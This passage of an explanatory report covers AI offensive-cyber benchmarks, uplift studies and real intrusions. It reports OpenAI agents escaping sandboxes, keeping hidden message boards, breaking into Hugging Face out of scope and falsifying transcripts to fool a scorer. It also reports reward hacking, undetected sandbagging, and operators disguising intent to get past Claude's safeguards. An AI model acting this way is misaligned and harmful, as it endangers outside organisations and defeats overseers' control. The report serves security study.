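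AISI has since needed harder ranges, and by December 2026 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved even the hardest.

### Attacks on real products

*FrontierCyber*, from the security firm Irregular, describes a benchmark that puts real products into a controlled setting. Each challenge specifies the product, the agent's starting position and the goal, but not how to reach the goal. An agent might control an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and have to read a file in the Downloads folder. In another challenge, the agent can only reach the phone through a text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

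As in the other tests, the agent proves success by finding a hidden string. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it may install an app with an unusual name on a phone and give the agent access only to the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to list a phone's apps, so if the unusual name appears in the model's reasoning, the agent has probably found a new vulnerability, even if it never reaches the goal.

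GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular has to predict the difficulty of challenges from such things as the age and complexity of the code, because nobody knows the solution beforehand. The predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

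There were only seven Elite challenges, so the zeros in the last row are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each would fail all seven nearly half the time. The result makes it unlikely that Astra could solve such challenges regularly, but an attacker with many possible targets may need to succeed only occasionally.

Irregular warns against comparing results from different versions of the benchmark. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol scored 19 of 197 (about 10%) on an earlier version, whereas it scored 15% on the version used for Astra.

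The same assessment describes a challenge in which Sol had to escape from a sandbox. In the sandbox software's public code, the model found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out that the installed version still had the flaw and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. The fixed version came out four days later. Real attackers also read public code, so looking there doesn't spoil the result as looking up the answer to a puzzle would.

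One of Astra's successes involved a flaw in a browser's V8-like engine, which runs web code, with the browser's sandbox disabled. On an ordinary computer the sandbox would be on, so that flaw alone would not give an intruder control.

### What people gain from AI help

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift among people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, held between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the others worked without AI.

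The participants attempted three attack chains, and AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many they completed. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may mainly have helped them get started.

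The result was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With two groups of about 78 people and a completion rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points. The margin for novices was wider still because they were only part of the sample. The trial therefore could not establish an 18-point gain, though a gain that large would matter a great deal in practice.

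Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, as *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports. The agents used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. They solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only minimally, to deal with hung processes.

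The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the trial, a participant had to know what to ask a chatbot, carry out its advice and describe what had gone wrong. A beginner can fail at any of these steps even if the model can give the right answer. An agent runs the commands itself and receives every error message, so the person's lack of skill matters much less.

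The follow-up also used newer models, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the switch to agents. It had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift directly. But if an agent can finish a task that almost no participant in the trial could complete, anyone able to install and start it gains a great deal. The follow-up is more relevant to current risk than the trial, because the trial's chatbots are now more than a year old.

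### From test scores to real danger

AISI acknowledges that its cyber ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. This makes agents look more dangerous than they would be against a well-guarded company.

Several of the ranges in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contain security software or honeypots, which are decoy machines that raise an alarm when someone touches them. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after an intruder has gained access to a network, and 46.3% when it received detailed hints. The agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left signs that could warn defenders. Because only some of the ranges had such defences, the overall scores do not measure how much the defences helped.

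In Irregular's separate test of evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. This suggests that skill at breaking in has grown faster than skill at staying hidden. This difference does little to protect an organisation like Harrow, where there may be nobody watching the alerts.

Testing without safeguards also exaggerates the danger from ordinary customers. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases. However, the researchers used ordinary instructions, and a determined attacker would try to trick the model.

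Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, also inflates scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a collection of 41 known V8 flaws, but OpenAI suspects that memorisation contributed. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used another published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended, and its score fell to 39%. Memory of published flaws may explain only part of the fall, because the original benchmark counts the best of five attempts and uses V8 on its own, while the new one also includes complete releases of Chrome. During the new test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have remembered because they had not been published.

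Other problems make models look weaker than they are. For example, some tasks may have no solution. Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every ExploitGym flaw, so nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks can be solved. All their runs together solved 239, so at least that many are solvable. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is between 17% of the solvable tasks (if all 898 are solvable) and 66% (if only those 239 are). Astra's later score corresponds to about 368 solved tasks, which lowers the upper figure to roughly 43%.

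Limits on time and turns have a similar effect. The two-hour limit in ExploitGym cut off 24% of Mythos Preview's runs and 36% of GPT-5.5's. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within 30 minutes. On OpenAI's set of recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5% when it could take at most 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. An attacker targeting one particular system could spend days on it.

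Saturation hides ability as well, because a model that barely solves the tasks gets the same perfect score as one that could solve much harder ones. A model might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do this, so there is little reason to think deliberate underperformance lowered the scores here. But low scores will become less reassuring as models improve.

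Limited budgets, unsolvable tasks and saturation mainly make tests understate a model's technical skill, although contamination makes them overstate it. Testing without defenders and with safeguards disabled overstates what an attacker could accomplish with that skill, so these errors do not simply cancel out. High scores on recent or unpublished flaws are therefore good evidence that a model can build exploits, but weaker evidence that it could rob a company with an alert security team.

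### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had to decide what such results meant for the release of GPT-6 Astra. Its internal rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, define capability levels that trigger safeguards. At the "High" level, the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before it releases a model. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

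A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither condition requires a particular benchmark score. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

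Two long experiments provided the most direct evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account, within 12 hours.

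OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's internal systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, so memorised information was unlikely to have helped. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software without guidance. The evidence that it can attack "many" such systems is weaker, because the long experiments covered only two. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, it tested in sandboxes without internet access, and Astra might have done better with the resources that OpenAI allowed. The designation is therefore based partly on extrapolating from two successes to a wider class of systems.

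Extrapolating is reasonable here because wrongly labelling a model "Critical" wastes OpenAI's time and money, while failing to apply the label when it is warranted could leave a dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work.

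## Real intrusions carried out by AI systems

Most tests leave out the security staff, ordinary users and accidents that an intruder meets on a real network. Several intrusions in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence of how AI systems perform under these conditions. In some, such as the theft from Harrow, a person ordered the attack and an AI system carried out much of it. In others, agents attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to, because the attack seemed useful for their task.

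### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its models in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

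Human operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code. Anthropic's model then explored the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from exploration to attack or decide what data to take. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second.

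The 80 to 90% figure measures the model's share of the activity, not its contribution to the success. A few human decisions about whom to attack and what to steal may have mattered more than thousands of automated requests. The model also slowed the operators down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results.

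The operators got around Claude's safeguards by hiding their intent to spy from it. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic could discover the campaign because the model ran on Anthropic's own computers, where it could see the instructions and the resulting commands. The company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the thirty targets would have had to detect the campaign themselves. Anthropic is the only source for most of this account.

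### Attacks that people directed in 2026

By 2026, security firms were finding AI agents in criminal break-ins as well. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes the first intrusion by an AI agent that the security firm Sysdig had recorded. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* dates it to 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a flaw in an internet-accessible notebook, a web page for running data-analysis code. The agent then found two sets of cloud credentials, used them from 11 network addresses, obtained a key to another machine and copied an internal database.

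All of this took less than an hour. The route resembles the one through Harrow's systems, where a password left on one machine gave access to the next. A company whose staff read overnight alerts in the morning would have learned of the theft long after it ended.

Clark emphasises how fast the intrusion was and how much of it happened in parallel. These signs suggest an agent, but a well-written conventional program can also act quickly. They also do not show which model the agent uses or who instructed it.

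VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports on a data-theft campaign that the research group OpenAnalysis reconstructed from the attacker's own files. The files described the compromise of at least 14 companies. Anthropic's Claude did most of the operational work, while OpenAI's Codex had a smaller role in research, reviewing reports and assessing the machines the attacker had reached. The logs show that the attacker set broad goals and left the technical steps to the agents.

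This division of labour resembles the one Anthropic described in 2025, but the operator here did not need to be a state. It also fits RAND's finding that agents could complete attack chains from instructions containing almost no security knowledge. The logs do not show how skilled this attacker was, since an expert might delegate the same work to save time.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report in August that traces the behaviour back to the spring.

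OpenAI's research agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another and, in many cases, from the internet. But they shared an internal store of downloadable software packages. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them through the store, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board.

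By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped by information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later intrusion.

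A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of real vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the store down, replaced it with a fresh copy and blocked the route the agents had used. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

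OpenAI's staff had seen most of the warning signs but had not recognised what they meant. It is not unusual for an agent to scan a network during a hacking test. Once the responders had fixed the flaw, the problem looked solved, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, with OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards switched off. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and began to build a new message board in the package store, this time writing messages as folder names. More than 50 agents joined within hours.

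Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

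The table combines OpenAI's account with the daily counts of agent actions from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The counts include only the actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct.

| Date | Actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as an outside base |
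| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, then ran their own instructions on them and took full control of at least one machine |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents gained control in further groups of machines, copied private data and entered the company's private network |
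| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents copied private source code before Hugging Face shut them out |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud services, private network and internal messaging. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached the working product.

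The attack had little effect on customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents also read some technical records of search queries.

The agents went from running code on one server to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, which had no active defenders, Hugging Face was a working company with security staff and monitoring. Its defences stopped the attack, but only after the agents had obtained much of what an ordinary thief would want.

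Cooperation made the agents more capable. One agent could use a credential that another had found, and agents near the end of their budgets ran risky experiments for the benefit of the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the same milestones, even with much more time. But the agents often cooperated clumsily, overwriting one another's work, crashing their own machines and acting on poorly supported theories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously for reasons the investigators could not establish. The attack might have gone further if the agents had continued.

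### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face's monitoring system used a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July. The attackers were mostly copies of an unreleased model inside a company that was a Hugging Face customer. The *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face correctly describes an attack by autonomous AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know which model had powered them. It considered either a hosted model that someone had tricked into cooperating or an open-weight model without restrictions.

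OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert on 19 July about a different attack led OpenAI to the answer. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

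On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

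Matching credentials could be a coincidence, because two intruders can steal the same password. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use either. Hugging Face alone could hardly have ruled out that a third party had hijacked an OpenAI machine, but OpenAI could check its own agents' transcripts. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

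Ten days had passed since the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tuned this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

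Hugging Face's records showed what had happened on its servers, but not what the agents had done elsewhere or why. While the company was expelling the agents, it retrieved some of their logs from the hijacked application at Modal. The agents had used this application as their base throughout the attack, so its logs contained many of the commands they had sent.

The investigators matched these commands with entries in Hugging Face's logs, which confirmed that the commands had reached the company's systems and showed their effects. The agents had split much of the material they sent into pieces and encrypted it. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after hosted models had refused to help with the investigation.

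The analysis produced a timeline of about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. On the busiest day, the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute over the full 24 hours. Hugging Face estimates that using AI for the analysis cut the work from days to hours.

The reconstruction depended partly on luck. The agents worked from a system that belonged to someone else, and it still contained readable logs when Hugging Face reached it. If they had worked from a server that their principal controlled, the investigators would probably have had only the victim's records.

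### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those probably have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

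Training had encouraged such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar shortcuts more likely. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

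This explains why the agents looked for shortcuts, but not why they chose Hugging Face. The company inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could already calculate the right answers. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the assigned vulnerability.

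The agents broke into another company to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. They could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scoring program, and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier transcripts. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had little time to check these labels, and the classifier was based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

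It is clearer that many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Agents occasionally acted on ethical objections. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts, apparently to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

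None of this suggests an intent to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Still, many agents continued after recognising they had no permission, which makes the incident different from an ordinary software malfunction. Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet, and asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

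The agents in the incident ran with fewer restrictions than customers' agents do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Even a low rate can produce many incidents when millions of people use agents.

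### AISI's disclosure and other cases

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. These agents already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox before they could reach anyone. An agent with legitimate internet access can therefore pick targets that its principal never intended without first escaping a sandbox.

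Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The behaviour therefore does not seem unique to OpenAI's research model, although hacking tests may provoke it unusually often.

OpenAI found more cases when it searched its old records. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of outside parties by late September and was still reviewing past activity. In some cases, agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, while in others they had only posted unwanted material on websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) covers one case that the company was slow to make public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from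 misaligned models* still describes the July intrusion as the most severe the company has found.

Other AI companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Such incidents may have become more common in 2026, but companies had also started to look for them and had less reason to fear admitting one once OpenAI had done so.

### Why the number of intrusions is unknown

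The public learns of an intrusion by an AI system only if somebody detects it, recognises the AI's part and discloses it. If half of all such intrusions are detected and recognised, and half of those become public, ten public cases represent 40 intrusions. If both fractions are one tenth, ten cases represent 1,000. Nobody has a good estimate of either fraction. OpenAI's review suggests that detection was poor, because the company apparently found many of the dozens of affected parties only when it went back through its records.

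The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because they did not act independently. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% took part. But a single message board drew in hundreds of agents, and without it there might have been no attack. Under slightly different conditions, thousands might have joined.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the operators used its hosted model, and OpenAnalysis could describe the data thefts because it had the attacker's files. OpenAI's and AISI's agents ran in tests with extensive transcripts. A careful criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no such evidence for others to find. The victim may notice the theft but never learn that an AI system carried it out.

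## Acting without being identified

Suppose that Harrow, the fictional freight company, discovers the next morning that its contracts were stolen. Its records show a foreign network address and the account of a technician who was asleep at the time. To trace the theft to the man who ordered it, investigators have to establish five links, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Link | What investigators must establish | Evidence in the Harrow case |
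|---|---|---|
| Act to machine | Which computer copied the contracts | The rented server's address in the cloud provider's records |
| Machine to AI agent | Whether an AI agent controlled that computer | The agent's files on the rented server |
| Agent to model | Which model the agent used, and where the model ran | Login details in those files; the AI developer's transcript |
| Model to operator | Who gave the instructions | The customer account, its payments and the addresses from which someone used it |
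| Operator to legal person | Which person or company is legally responsible | Identity documents, bank records, messages to the competitor |

Now suppose that the company that rented out the server ignores requests from foreign police. Harrow knows the server's address, but investigators cannot search the machine. Without the agent's files, they cannot tell which model it used, so they do not know which AI developer to ask. The developer may still have the man's payment details and his order to steal, but it has no reason to connect them with Harrow. The inquiry stops at the server, although the evidence for all the later links is intact.

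If investigators can establish each link in 80% of cases, and the links are independent, they will establish all five links in only about a third of cases. Real investigations can do better because some evidence lets investigators skip the earlier links. If an employee of the competitor reports that a man offered her Harrow's contracts, the police can start with him and work back to the server.

### How investigators identify human attackers

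Attribution was difficult long before AI agents existed. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes it as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, and rejects the common view that investigators either solve a case or reach a dead end. The work takes place on three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intruder got in. Operational analysts combine this with other information to reconstruct the attack and profile the attacker. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because an exploit's code rarely reveals a motive.

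Many technical clues exist because attackers reuse servers and code to save effort, so one intrusion can lead investigators to another. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared important parts with a spying program called Duqu. Those parts were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both.

Working hours and language can also help investigators identify hackers. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American organisations. The officers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai, except at lunchtime. In another case, researchers found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Such clues are easy to fake, so investigators use them mainly to corroborate other evidence.

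Careless mistakes can help investigators identify people who try to stay anonymous. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used to ask for technical help, in a post that included an email address containing his real name. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to switch on his anonymising service before joining a chat that the FBI was watching.

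The resources behind an attack also narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet used four or five zero-days, and its makers needed centrifuges like Iran's to test it on. Few governments could have managed this, and probably no private group could. Motive narrows the list further, since criminals want credit card numbers and spies want military plans.

Governments can use sources that security companies lack. When intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s, investigators combined technical traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

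Rid and Buchanan also describe a case in which one researcher used public information for the last steps in identifying an attacker. Nathaniel Hartley of the security firm CrowdStrike found the nickname "cpyy" in several coordinated break-ins. Registration data linked the nickname to a man's name, and the man's online photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that other leading security firms are more sceptical of research into online personas.

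### What changes when an agent does the work

An AI agent weakens several of the clues that investigators use to identify an intruder. It can work at any hour, so the times of its commands reveal little about where the person directing it lives. It can write file names and comments in any major language. Rid and Buchanan observed that code shared by many intruders does little to identify any of them. Similarly, the style of code written by a model with millions of users might identify the model, but not the customer.

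Technical skill will also become a weaker clue to who carried out an attack. Stuxnet's zero-days suggested a state was responsible because they were so hard to find. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited Linux flaws at a cost of less than $1,300 each. Once models this capable are widely available, a sophisticated exploit will no longer rule out a small criminal group. Knowledge of a particular target will remain a useful clue for longer, because a model cannot give attackers rare equipment, such as a centrifuge, to practise on.

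An agent could also imitate another group. Security firms publish detailed reports on the habits of known hackers, and a model can read all of them. But a convincing imitation must also be consistent with other evidence, such as the servers used, the choice of targets and whatever intelligence agencies overhear, and the agent controls only some of this.

It is less clear that agents make fewer careless mistakes than people. Agents do not get tired and forget precautions, but the ones that attacked Hugging Face left readable logs on the hijacked machine they used as a base. A principal can also still make mistakes.

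Speed matters most when an attack crosses borders. An agent can work through machines in several countries within minutes, while police usually need a separate legal request for each country, and some records may expire before the requests arrive. Human intruders also route their attacks through foreign machines, but an agent makes this easier.

### "AI henchmen"

A principal might also prefer an AI agent to a human accomplice because it is less likely to betray him. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. It calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows his instructions. An "AI henchman" is a loyal agent that obeys the law only when this serves its principal. It still avoids many offences, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

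In simple terms, a henchman breaks the law when

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit to the principal, *L* is his loss if the authorities hold him responsible, and *p* is the chance that they do. If a theft brings in $100,000 and a conviction would cost the principal $1 million, the theft pays whenever *p* is below 10%. Better concealment lowers *p*, so it makes more crimes worthwhile.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why AI henchmen would be good at concealment. A human accomplice may testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an agent without interests of its own has nothing to gain from a deal. Its memory may be erasable. It lacks the impulsiveness that often gives criminals away, and it can work across borders behind layers of software that hide its identity. It might even conceal the crime from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. The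 article describes a fictional assassination in 2032, in which a president's AI agents copy the coding style of well-known foreign hackers.

States have long hidden their part in attacks by leaving the work to non-state groups, a practice that *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines. Someone whose AI agent commits a crime can now claim that it acted without orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The instructions given to the agent may be the only evidence of whether the claim is true.

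Those instructions are also the main weakness of the henchman argument. A human accomplice can stay silent or misremember, but a transcript may contain the principal's order word for word. The principal can erase the transcript only if he controls every copy, and a developer that hosts the model may keep one. The argument is therefore much stronger for an open-weight model run on a private machine.

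An AI agent may also refuse an attacker's instructions. In the 2026 data thefts from at least 14 companies, OpenAI's Codex refused several of the attacker's requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation, according to VPNCentral. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to make such refusals reliable by designing agents to obey the law.

### Agents that run whole campaigns

An AI henchman may still need someone to rent its servers and pay its bills. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent would do this itself. This hypothetical AI system could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision, at the level of a criminal group with about ten experienced hackers and a budget of up to $1 million. It would have to set up its own computers, coordinate its copies, raise money, avoid shutdown and adapt when defenders respond.

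Such independence would help a principal stay hidden. Each time he rents a server for the agent or restarts it after a failure, he creates another record that could identify him. He therefore has a reason to leave more to the agent, although this makes it harder to stop. If he loses control of it altogether, investigators could at best discover who started it, perhaps months earlier, because nobody is still giving it orders.

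If AI capabilities double every seven or eight months, these systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. AISI's latest estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks is shorter, so the systems may arrive sooner.

An independent agent needs resources that are hard to obtain anonymously. The files of a large open-weight model take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a typical malicious program takes up a few megabytes. An intruder could hardly hide such a model and the processors it needs inside a victim's network. The model would usually run elsewhere and exchange messages with a small program on the victim's machine, and defenders can look for those messages. Whoever rents out the processors has a customer record, and if the agent steals computing time instead, the owner may notice the bill.

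Money creates similar problems. Banks open accounts for people and companies, so an agent would need a stolen identity, a front company or a human helper. Cryptocurrency avoids some of the banks' identity checks, but many exchanges ask for identification before converting it into ordinary money. Even North Korean operatives who used AI to obtain remote jobs at American companies needed people in the United States to host their work laptops. Every such helper is a potential witness who, unlike an AI accomplice, may testify as part of a plea bargain.

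### The records agents leave behind

Agents can also leave much more evidence than a human intruder does. Programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep a history of their sessions on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many of these histories from attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

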